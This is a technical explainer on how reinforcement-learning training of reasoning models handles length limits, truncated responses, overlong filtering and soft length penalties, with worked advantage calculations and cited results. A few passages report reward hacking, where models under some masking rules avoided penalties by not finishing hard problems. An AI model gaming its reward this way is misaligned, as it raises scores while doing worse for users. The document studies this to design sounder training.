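# Length penalties and cut-off responses in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

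## How reasoning models are trained under a length limit

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. On a hard mathematics problem, the working may run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks. Developers train this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, including both the working and the answer, is called a response. Since a response could in principle go on forever, developers set a length limit in tokens, and generation stops there whether or not the model has finished. They use rewards that depend on length partly to deal with responses cut off by the limit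 and partly to make models less long-winded.

### Learning from checked answers

Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its first, general training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into imitation of example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last is the newest and suits tasks where a program can decide whether an answer is right. The best-documented large case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box, which a program compares with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A smaller rule rewards the model for putting its working and its answer in the right places, but nothing grades the working itself. DeepSeek left proofs out of the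 training problems because their correctness is hard to determine, and it did not use a second neural network as a judge because models learn to exploit such judges over a long training run.

The method raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model had not first been trained to imitate worked examples.

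Most public runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well a response should be expected to do. GRPO drops that network and compares responses with one another. For each problem the model generates a group of responses (16 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's case), the checker scores them all, and each response i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

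Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of eight responses with three correct, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Balanced Aggregation*: with k correct responses out of G, each correct one gets √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G−k)). The values always sum to zero across the group (3 × 1.29 ≈ 5 × 0.77), and a correct response counts for more when fewer responses are correct. With only one correct response in eight, that response gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each.

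If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely copied open recipe for GRPO-style training, therefore discards such problems and draws new ones until the batch is full, a step called dynamic sampling. Its checker gives −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, which doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The choice between −1 and 0 matters when rewards can take a third value, as they do with a length penalty.

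Every token in a response receives the response's advantage. The algorithm raises each token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, within a clipping range that keeps one update from moving any probability too far. With the usual setting of 0.2, for example, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up from 0.01 once it passes 0.012. This method assigns credit imprecisely, because a sound step in a failed response becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure, and a response cut off by the length limit may contain only sound steps.

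### Why generation has to stop somewhere

Generating responses is the slow part of training, because tokens must be generated in sequence, while the update can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that generation took 50% to 76% of the time of a training step, with higher shares on tasks that had longer responses. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a share of 64% to 82%, rising with the length limit.

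Much of that time is spent waiting, because in the standard arrangement the update cannot begin until the last response is complete, and response lengths are very uneven. When *RollPacker* (2025) trained on mathematics, code and open-ended tasks, three quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Processors that had finished their share sat idle. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a run of DeepSeek-R1 with 256 responses spread over 16 processors, in which the last eight or fewer responses took between 30% and 80% of the generation time. *Seer* (2025) reports nearly half for the same phase. All of these papers propose ways to reduce such delays, which is some reason to choose workloads where the delays are bad, but their results agree across quite different models and hardware.

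*DORA* (2026) concludes that extra computing power cannot remove the delay caused by the longest responses. To generate each new token, the machine must read through the model and a stored record of all the previous tokens, so the speed of memory is the constraint. Memory capacity also matters because the stored record grows with every token. When space runs short, the system delays or interrupts requests, which, as *Seer* notes, holds up the very long ones further. Better scheduling can't help much either, because a step cannot end before its longest response does. Gholipour and colleagues found that the median step took only 0.3% to 1.4% longer than the theoretical minimum, which the longest response set in every workload. When they gave the scheduler the exact length of every response in advance, the finishing time changed by no more than 0.2%. The remaining options are to generate the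 longest response faster or to stop it early.

Developers limit response length during training, and the limits have grown with the models. *DeepSeekMath* used 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens for its first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Both response length and accuracy jumped when the limit changed, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. *DORA* points out that the long responses that slow training also carry some of the richest learning signal, so a limit saves time but loses some of that signal.

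### What truncation does to the reward

Generation ends when the model emits its end marker or reaches the length limit. If it reaches the limit first, the response is truncated and usually has no answer, because the answer normally comes last. The checker finds no boxed answer and returns the same score as for a wrong one. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, points out that valid reasoning then gets a score of zero.

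Suppose one of the five "wrong" responses in the group of eight was cut off 200 tokens before it would have reached the correct answer. Had it finished, four of the eight would have been right, each with an advantage of +1.00. Instead it gets −0.77, and the algorithm lowers the probability of every token in it. The advantage of the other three correct responses rises from +1.00 to +1.29, so the update also over-rewards whatever they have in common, including being shorter. Developers can keep the failing mark for truncated responses, reduce the penalty, or leave those responses out of the update.

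How often this happens depends on the task. In most of the workloads that Gholipour and colleagues measured, the 99th-percentile response was roughly 10 to 37 times as long as the median. The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems under an 8,192-token limit, where the median response was 5,434 tokens, about two thirds of the limit, and the 99th percentile was at the limit. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, chose a limit of 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses would exceed it when training began.

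### Why responses grow during training

A length limit that fits at the start of training may later be too short, because responses tend to lengthen. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily, with no reward for length, as the model began to check its work and try other approaches. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of changes in response length. One is the reward, which favours longer responses if they are more often correct. This effect depends a good deal on the choice of problems. With the same vision-language model and algorithm, responses shrank during training on a broad set of science and chart questions but grew once harder mathematics was added.

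The other cause is how the training algorithm averages the loss, the quantity it optimises. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses. Every response therefore has equal weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. Consider two wrong responses in the same group, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, both with an advantage of −0.77. Each token of the longer response is penalised a tenth as much as each token of the shorter one. Among correct responses, each token of a shorter one is reinforced more strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

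Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, divides each response's loss by a fixed constant instead of the response's own length. In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), both versions produced longer responses as the reward rose. Responses kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO after the reward began to level off, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong responses to test problems. This suggests that the averaging rule contributes to the lengthening, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The early growth under both versions is evidence that some of the lengthening is real learning.

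Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after noticing that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which per-response averaging punished too weakly. They switched to per-token averaging, which gives every token in the group the same weight. This raised the AIME 2024 score by only one percentage point, from 41% to 42%, but they valued the change more for steadier training and healthier growth in response length.

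Per-token averaging is also biased. In each group, the correct and the wrong responses influence the update in proportion to their average length. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so the push away from them outweighs the push toward correct ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on two small models and two training sets. At the end of training, per-response averaging scored one to three points higher with both sets for Qwen3-1.7B, while for Qwen2.5-Math-7B each rule scored higher with one set. They propose averaging per token within the correct and the wrong responses separately, then combining the two averages.

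Researchers disagree about how much the averaging rule matters. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the length bias is minor in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong responses roughly cancel out, and that it becomes serious only in a related algorithm, GSPO, where it made responses shorter. Measurements by Nohara and colleagues help reconcile these accounts. With per-response averaging, wrong responses became much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no prior training in long reasoning. Training was stable on a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses to the same problem varied in length less than half as much. Because the bias depends on a wide spread of lengths within the group, it should matter more when training starts from a base model than from one that has already learned to reason.

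### Two aims for a length reward

Developers make the reward depend on length for two separate purposes. The first is to reduce the noise that truncation causes when a response that was reasoning well is cut off and scored as a failure. This concerns only responses near or beyond the limit. Success means higher accuracy or steadier training, and average length may well increase. Raising the limit can also address this problem.

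The second aim is to make the model cheaper to run by using fewer tokens at the same accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "length inflation" for growth in response length that raises costs without a proportional gain in quality. After standard GRPO training, the model in the paper's comparison averaged 12,885 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and still averaged 5,788 on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition questions that are mostly much easier. Training for this aim tries to shorten every response, including a correct one that was never in danger of truncation but used 3,000 tokens when 1,000 would have been enough.

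The literature often conflates two aims of length penalties, saving compute and reducing noise in the reward. For instance, Li and colleagues list the penalty from *DAPO* alongside others designed to save compute, although Yu and colleagues introduced it to reduce reward noise and did not apply it to responses well below the limit. A developer should decide which aim applies before choosing a penalty, because a result can meet one aim and fail the other.

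### How experiments measure the outcome

Models answer with some randomness, so a single attempt per problem doesn't measure accuracy reliably. Mean@k, also written avg@k or Acc@k, is the average accuracy over k sampled responses per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. A problem that the model gets right in two of eight attempts adds 0.25 to the total for mean@8 and 1 to the total for pass@8. Mean@k estimates how often a single response will be correct, while pass@k indicates how many problems the model can solve given several attempts. Pass@k also matters for training, because if no response in the group is correct, there is no correct response to reinforce.

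Repeated sampling matters most on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues sampled each AIME problem 32 times. Nohara and colleagues used 64 samples per problem on AIME and 16 on MATH-500.

During training, developers also watch entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p·ln p over the tokens' probabilities p. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.06. When entropy falls too low, the responses in a group become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO few differences to compare. Very high entropy tends to come with rambling and repetition. Yu and colleagues track entropy together with response length and accuracy on held-out problems, because a fall in length and accuracy is a warning sign of collapse.

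Most of the public evidence comes from small open models. Nohara and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues used models with 1.7 and 7 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model in *DAPO* is large for this literature, and DeepSeek-R1, with several hundred billion parameters, is far outside the usual range. Researchers use small models mainly because comparing penalties takes many full training runs, which are expensive. In the study by Nohara and colleagues, the slowest run in each setting took at least 576 processor-hours, or three days on eight processors, even though the models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

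## Deciding what reward a truncated response gets

A truncated response has no final answer to check, so the developer must decide what score to give it. The default is to score it as wrong. A developer can also score it lower than a wrong answer, or use overlong filtering, which leaves the response out of the training loss so that the update neither rewards nor punishes it. Several teams have tested filtering, some on models of nearly the same size, and reached opposite conclusions. Their runs differed in how many responses hit the length limit, and in whether those responses were sound reasoning that needed more tokens or text that would never have ended. These differences explain much but not all of the disagreement.

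### Four ways to score one group

Suppose a model trained with GRPO gives eight responses to a problem. Three are correct, three are wrong and two hit the length limit. If the truncated ones count as wrong, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77.

Filtering can remove the truncated responses either after or before computing the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. *DAPO* computes both from all eight rewards, then masks the two truncated responses so that they contribute nothing to the loss. The correct responses keep their advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones keep −0.77. The other version removes the truncated responses first, which leaves three 1s and three 0s. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1.

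Scoring a truncated response below a wrong answer requires a third reward value. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response over the limit, because repetition had made about 10% of the outputs in their early tests abnormally long. With these values, the mean in the example is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.781. A "negative reward" for truncated responses does not necessarily place them below wrong answers. On *DAPO*'s scale, a wrong answer also gets −1, so a truncated response with −1 is scored the same as a wrong answer.

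| Rule for truncated responses | Each correct response (3) | Each wrong response (3) | Each truncated response (2) | Sum over the six finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.55 |
| Score below a wrong answer | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 | +2.88 |
| Mask after averaging | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | +1.55 |
| Remove before averaging | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last column roughly measures how strongly each rule pushes the model to finish. A positive sum means the update raises the probability of finished responses on balance, which leaves less probability for responses that run to the limit. Counting truncated responses as wrong also gives them a matching sum of −1.55. Masking them after averaging removes this negative sum but keeps the positive one. Removing them before averaging eliminates the push to finish, so the model learns only which of its finished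 responses were right.

The contrast is sharper in a group with three correct responses, five truncated ones and none that finished with a wrong answer. If truncated responses count as wrong, the correct ones again get an advantage of +1.29 and the truncated ones −0.77, and the model can learn only to finish. If the algorithm removes the truncated responses first, three identical rewards remain and the group provides no learning signal. A very tight length limit can also leave a group with no signal under any rule that gives truncated and wrong responses the same reward. *DLER* (2025) describes runs in which a substantial share of problems earned zero on all 16 responses, mainly because all 16 were too long.

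The extra penalty also changes the advantage of wrong responses. In the example, this advantage is close to zero, so the model learns little from its mistakes. It becomes positive whenever truncated responses outnumber correct ones. With one correct, five wrong and two truncated responses, the mean reward is −0.125 and each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.21. The update then makes the wrong responses more likely because they were not truncated. Tan and colleagues fixed this by capping the advantage of wrong responses at zero and raising that of correct ones to at least the smallest positive value in the group. They combined the −1 score with a length reward for correct answers and with other changes, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the −1 score alone.

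### When the failing mark is misleading

A failing mark is misleading when the response would have reached the correct answer with a higher token limit. But if both truncated responses in the example were just repeating one paragraph, they would have failed at any limit, so the mark would be accurate.

A misleading reward for a truncated response does more harm under per-token averaging, because truncated responses are the longest in the group. For example, if six responses finish at an average of 3,000 tokens and two are cut off at a limit of 8,192, the two truncated responses supply 16,384 of the group's 34,384 tokens, or nearly half.

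The failing mark also changes what the model learns first. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a family of open reasoning models, splits the average reward on a problem into two factors:

average reward = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish)

Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong or truncated one gets 0. If 60% of responses finish and half of those are right, the average reward is 0.30. A model that learns to finish 80% of the time at the same accuracy gets 0.40 without reasoning any better. If accuracy among finished responses fell to 45%, the average reward would still rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

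Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model followed this pattern under an 8K limit (about 8,000 tokens). About 40% of its responses hit the limit at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall training accuracy rose because far fewer responses hit the limit, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and began to improve only afterwards. The fall may have occurred partly because long attempts at hard problems, which would earlier have hit the limit, now finished, often with wrong answers.

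*PAEC* (2026) shows the same adaptation starting from a lower truncation rate. With a limit shorter than the commonly used 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of responses were too long when training began, but that share soon dropped and stayed low. A developer who wants shorter responses may welcome this, but one who wants the model to reason at length may worry that it has learned to cut its reasoning short.

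### Results with and without filtering

The best-known result in favour of filtering comes from *DAPO*. Plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, and overlong filtering raised this to 36% and made training steadier. In the paper's table, only dynamic sampling brought a larger gain. Each row adds one technique to those above it, and the last row reaches 50%, so a reader would naturally assume that the final model used filtering.

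verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for this method in the training library that the paper used, contradicts that assumption. It states that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering, because filtering overlaps with soft overlong punishment, the gradual penalty near the limit. The library's version of the method leaves filtering out altogether. Its reproduction runs reached 44% where the paper's table gives 41%, 50% where the table gives 42%, and 52% for the full method against the paper's 50%.

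The documentation is probably right about the best run. Even if it isn't, the reproductions show that the method can reach its headline score without filtering. The six-point gain is evidence, from one comparison, that filtering out truncated responses can work better than simply marking them as failures when nothing else in the reward deals with long responses. It does not show that filtering helps once a soft penalty is in place.

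In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. In each stage they compared filtering out truncated responses with giving them a negative reward, starting both runs from the same model. At 8K, where about 30% of responses hit the limit at the start, filtering was clearly better. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K the model trained without filtering did better.

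The test's 32K-token limit could have caused that last result. Training with filtering puts less pressure on a model to keep its answers short, so the limit might cut off more of them. The team therefore retested both 32K models with a limit of 64K tokens. LiveCodeBench, in the table, is a set of programming problems.

| Test | With filtering, 32K test limit | Without filtering, 32K test limit | With filtering, 64K test limit | Without filtering, 64K test limit |
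|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

When the test allowed longer responses, the gap on AIME shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3. The team puts the standard deviation of a 64-sample score on AIME 2024 at 0.7 points, so the remaining gaps in mathematics could easily be chance. Much of the advantage on AIME at 32K apparently came from writing more concisely. The three-point gap on the newer programming problems did not shrink, so truncation during the test cannot explain it. Filtering brought no benefit on any of the four tests, even at twice the training limit. This contradicts the DeepCoder project's earlier claim that filtering helps models use longer limits.

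The limit and the difficulty of the problems both rose as training progressed, so the experiment cannot show which of these three changes made filtering lose its value. Each later stage also started from a model that had trained with filtering, so the 32K result supports switching filtering off late but doesn't show that a model trained without it from the beginning would have done as well. At 8K, filtering seems to have limited the damage from a short limit more than it improved the model. After 1,200 steps of that stage, the model scored 44.6 on AIME 2025, down from 48.4 before training, and Liu, Yang and colleagues kept the stage because it made the next one more productive.

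The Skywork team found no benefit from filtering at the same 8K limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and compared giving truncated responses a failing mark with both versions of filtering. When they removed truncated responses before averaging, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but the share of truncated responses also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this apparent reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Masking after averaging gave results between the other two, as expected from the sums in the table of advantages.

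On AIME 2024 with a 32K-token limit, all three models were equally accurate, but the one trained with a failing mark for truncated responses used far fewer tokens. Skywork's main run did not mask truncated responses, and its first stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. When the team raised the limit, responses grew longer again and accuracy rose, so any noise the failing mark had introduced did no lasting harm.

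The two 8K experiments started with similar shares of truncated responses, 30% and 40%, so the starting share does not explain why only one team saw a benefit from filtering. The starting models and training problems differed, and either might matter. The Skywork result shows that a large truncated share is not enough to make filtering worthwhile.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, looked at what the truncated responses contained. They trained Qwen3-8B and its base version at several limits and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Filtering helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. Many of the responses truncated at 20K were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, while more of those truncated at 8K were extended reasoning that had reached the limit. This fits the pattern in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, since a higher limit cuts off fewer sound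 responses and so leaves fewer for filtering to protect.

They also found that, without filtering, repetitive responses made up a growing share of the truncated ones as Qwen3-8B trained, while with filtering the share stayed low. They infer that filtering helps the model learn when to emit its end marker. This inference is shaky because they measured repetitive responses only as a share of truncated ones. At 20K, the models trained with filtering wrote longer responses, and if more responses with sound reasoning hit the limit, the repetitive share would fall even if the number of repetitive responses stayed the same. The number of repetitive responses per thousand sampled would be better evidence.

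According to *rStar2-Agent* (2025), filtering instead increased the number of responses that hit the limit during the development of a 14-billion-parameter model, and it brought no benefit. The team went back to a negative reward and found truncated responses to be a useful training signal. They also tried a rule to detect repeated phrases, but it harmed response length and reasoning scores, so they eventually rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. They present these failures as lessons from one project and do not claim that the methods cannot work elsewhere.

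### The objection that masking creates no pressure

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* ("rollouts" are sampled responses), the blogger kalomaze argues that developers should never filter truncated responses. Users get whatever the finished model produces, including responses that never end, but filtering trains the model as if those responses did not occur. Kalomaze thinks developers who dislike overlong responses should train the model to avoid them, and calls filtering "the absence of pressure." Kalomaze therefore rejects verl's remark that filtering and soft overlong punishment overlap, because only the punishment discourages long responses.

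The post adds that hard problems usually need longer responses. Filtering therefore removes more of the training signal from hard problems than from easy ones, and a model might get worse at the problems that reasoning is meant to solve.

One of kalomaze's complaints about *DAPO* is that truncated responses lower the group average before the algorithm discards them, which biases the advantages of the remaining responses. That is true, but the bias also keeps the sum of advantages over finished responses positive, which pushes the model towards finishing. Removing truncated responses before computing the average is cleaner, but it also removes that push, and in the Skywork comparison truncation increased with this version.

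kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to openly reproduce DeepSeek-R1, as a cautionary case. The Open-R1 team called filtering essential to stable training, then saw rewards go up while test scores went down. They reported that the problem went away when they raised the batch size from 32 to 128 problems. kalomaze doubts that this fixed it, since one of the runs with larger batches also seemed to be heading for a decline, and suspects that the filter was the cause. kalomaze concedes that too many other things varied to prove this, so the case adds little to the evidence from controlled comparisons.

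A defender of filtering can answer that a failing mark penalizes truncated responses whether or not their reasoning is good. Early in training under a short limit, a third of all responses may be cut off, and many of those may be on the way to a correct answer. Once the model has learned to fit the limit, the responses that still reach it are more often repetitive, so a failing mark is usually accurate. On this view, noise from undeserved failing marks is the larger problem early in training, and the lack of pressure to finish within the limit becomes the larger problem later. This is roughly the pattern that Liu, Yang and colleagues observed across their four stages.

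This reply assumes that the early phase will end, but filtering doesn't guarantee that the truncated share will fall. kalomaze grants that a mask could be harmless alongside a soft penalty if the penalty works so well that the mask stops applying, but points out that many public implementations use the mask without the penalty. Experiments without a soft penalty have had mixed results. Average response length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*'s 8K stage, while truncation increased in the runs from Skywork and *rStar2-Agent*.

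### What happens when the mask covers every long response

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 24 responses per problem, a length limit of 16K tokens and a target length of 4K. Responses that passed the target counted as overlong but could continue up to the limit, so the checker could mark most of them as right or wrong, which is impossible when generation stops at the target. They compared five rules. A dash in the table means they masked the response.

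| Rule | Short and correct | Long and correct | Short and wrong | Long and wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shorter responses; the baseline for comparison |
| Mask all wrong responses | 1 | 0 | – | – | Collapse |
| Mask long correct responses | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | Higher accuracy than the baseline, longer responses |
| Mask long correct and short wrong responses | 1 | – | – | 0 | Collapse |
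| Mask all long responses | 1 | – | 0 | – | Long and mostly wrong responses after about 200 steps |

The last rule is the closest to overlong filtering, and its result supports kalomaze. The rule penalizes short wrong answers but neither rewards nor penalizes responses longer than 4K tokens, right or wrong, so the model can avoid the penalty by writing past 4K tokens on problems it is likely to get wrong. It began doing this after about 200 steps. Its long responses were almost all incorrect, although training did not collapse.

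Skywork's formula shows why this increases reward. A rule that ignores unfinished responses rewards only the second factor, accuracy among responses that finish. Suppose a model reliably solves five out of ten problems and has a 20% chance of solving each of the others. If it finishes all ten, it gets six right on average, which is 60% of finished responses. If it finishes only the five it is sure of, accuracy among finished responses rises to 100%, but the number of correct answers falls to five. Removing unfinished responses before averaging therefore favours finishing only five, even though a user would prefer the model to finish all ten.

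The two collapses have a different cause. In both, length alone predicted the reward. When Wu and colleagues masked all wrong responses, only correct ones remained, so short responses got a reward of 1 and long ones got 0. After about 400 steps, the model's entropy rose sharply and its responses shrank until it stopped reasoning. The other collapsing rule compared short correct responses with long wrong ones, so length again predicted the reward perfectly. The comparison therefore needs to include short wrong responses to teach the model that being short is not enough.

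The results for one of the five rules support filtering. Masking only the long responses that turned out to be correct gave better accuracy than punishing them, though outputs were somewhat longer. So giving good reasoning a failing reward does harm, as *DAPO* argued. To apply this rule, a developer must generate well past the target to find out which responses are correct, which uses up the time that a short limit is supposed to save.

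Wu and colleagues also tried stopping generation at 4K tokens and giving every truncated response a zero. This produced the best combination of accuracy and length of all the runs. The rewarded responses were much the same as in the baseline, correct ones under 4K tokens, but the punished ones averaged about 4K tokens instead of 6K. Giving truncated responses a zero therefore worked well in the setting where it should create the most noise. However, the model was small and the team wanted short responses, so the result is weaker evidence for a developer who wants the highest accuracy regardless of length.

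### Choosing a rule by share truncated and stage of training

None of these experiments varied only the share of truncated responses, so any threshold is partly a judgement. Developers should count truncated responses as wrong when about 10% of responses or fewer hit the limit. The run in *PAEC* began near that level and adapted without help. Developers should do the same in late stages with limits of 24K and above, where filtering out truncated responses made no difference or did harm.

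When 30% or more of responses hit the limit at the start of training, the choice depends on how those responses would have ended. A developer can find out by letting a few hundred of them continue to a much higher limit and checking the answers. If most become repetitive or end wrong, the failing mark is accurate and should stay. If many end correctly, the limit is too low for this model, and raising it addresses the cause. If memory or time rules that out, a developer who wants shorter responses can keep the failing mark, as Skywork did without losing accuracy at 32K. One who wants to protect long reasoning can filter out truncated responses for a limited period, masking them after computing the group's average reward rather than before.

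When 10% to 30% of responses are truncated, it is better to start by giving them a failing reward, because the truncated share usually falls without further changes. Filtering out truncated responses becomes worth trying if accuracy on held-out problems, measured with a generous token limit, drops while the model is adapting to the training limit.

Filtering should end when the truncated share falls below about 10%, when a higher limit makes truncation rare, or as soon as the share starts to climb. To catch a climb, a developer needs to log the truncated share, overall accuracy and accuracy among finished responses separately. If accuracy among finished responses rises while overall accuracy falls, the model is avoiding wrong answers by not finishing. Scoring truncated responses below wrong answers is worth considering only if repetitive responses persist under the ordinary failing score,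 and then only with Tan and colleagues' cap, which prevents wrong answers from earning a positive advantage.

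## Setting a soft penalty just below the limit

When truncated responses count as wrong, a correct response that ends one token before the length limit earns the same full reward as one that finishes with plenty of room, while a response cut off just before its answer gets the failing mark. *DAPO* introduced soft overlong punishment, which lowers the reward gradually over the last stretch before the limit.

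### The formula and a worked example

The penalty depends on the response's length L, the length limit M, and the width W of the penalty zone, which is the stretch of tokens just below the limit.

| Response length | Penalty | With M = 20,480 and W = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to M − W | 0 | 0 up to 16,384 tokens |
| From M − W to M | ((M − W) − L) / W | (16,384 − L) / 4,096 |
| Above M | −1 | −1 |

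The right-hand column uses *DAPO*'s settings. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5. The penalty reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, and since generation stops there, the bottom row never applies. The training program adds the penalty to the correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

Suppose a group has four responses. One is correct and short, one is correct at 18,432 tokens, one is short and wrong, and one hits the limit without an answer. Their total rewards are 1, 0.5, −1 and −2. The mean is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 1.19, so the advantages are about +1.15, +0.73, −0.52 and −1.36. Without the penalty, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1.

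The long correct response keeps a positive advantage, so the update still makes it more likely, though less strongly than the short correct one. The update pushes the truncated response down more strongly. The short wrong answer incurred no penalty, but the push against it falls by about half because the truncated response lowers the group's mean reward.

The penalty does not change the reward for responses shorter than 16,384 tokens. A correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 3,000 tokens or 15,000, and if every response in a group ends before the penalty zone, their advantages are the same as they would be without the penalty. The penalty therefore won't make a model concise in general. Correct responses still always score higher than wrong ones, because a correct response never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1.

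The word "soft" is a little misleading, since the score still drops sharply at the limit. A correct response that finishes at 20,479 tokens scores about 0, and a response cut off one token later scores −2. Without the penalty, the two would score 1 and −1, also a two-point drop. Sound reasoning that is cut off at the limit therefore scores lower with the penalty than without it. The penalty can reduce the noise from truncation only indirectly, by training the model to finish earlier so that fewer responses reach the limit.

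### The measured gain

In *DAPO*'s cumulative table of results, the soft penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38% to 41%. Each row has a single score, with no repeated training runs. Sampling each problem many times makes the test less noisy, but it can't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. *DAPO* warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a training run.

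verl's reproduction gives some idea of the size of that variation. Its 44% for the recipe in the 41% row is three points higher, a difference as large as the gain credited to the penalty.

The order of the rows also matters. The penalty was added before per-token averaging, so it pushed less hard against long responses than it does in the finished recipe, where its contribution might be larger or smaller than three points. It is also unclear whether the two runs being compared used overlong filtering, because the table conflicts with verl's documentation. The result is encouraging for a 32-billion-parameter base model, but it is not enough evidence to count on a three-point gain.

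### Width, size and wrong answers

The penalty zone in *DAPO* takes up the last fifth of the length limit, and the reward falls by 0.024 for every 100 tokens inside it. Halving the zone's width would double that rate. The paper does not compare widths, so the choice has to rest on how the penalty works. A very narrow zone contains hardly any finished responses, so nearly all of the penalty falls on truncated ones, which amounts to scoring them below a wrong answer. A very wide zone reduces the reward for many responses that were not at risk of being cut off.

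The starting model's response lengths are a reasonable guide to how wide to make the penalty zone. With 16 responses per problem, a zone that contains 5% of all responses would affect at least one response in about 56% of groups if lengths were independent. The real share will be lower because long responses cluster on hard problems. If almost no responses fall in the zone, the developer should widen it or accept that the penalty affects only truncated responses.

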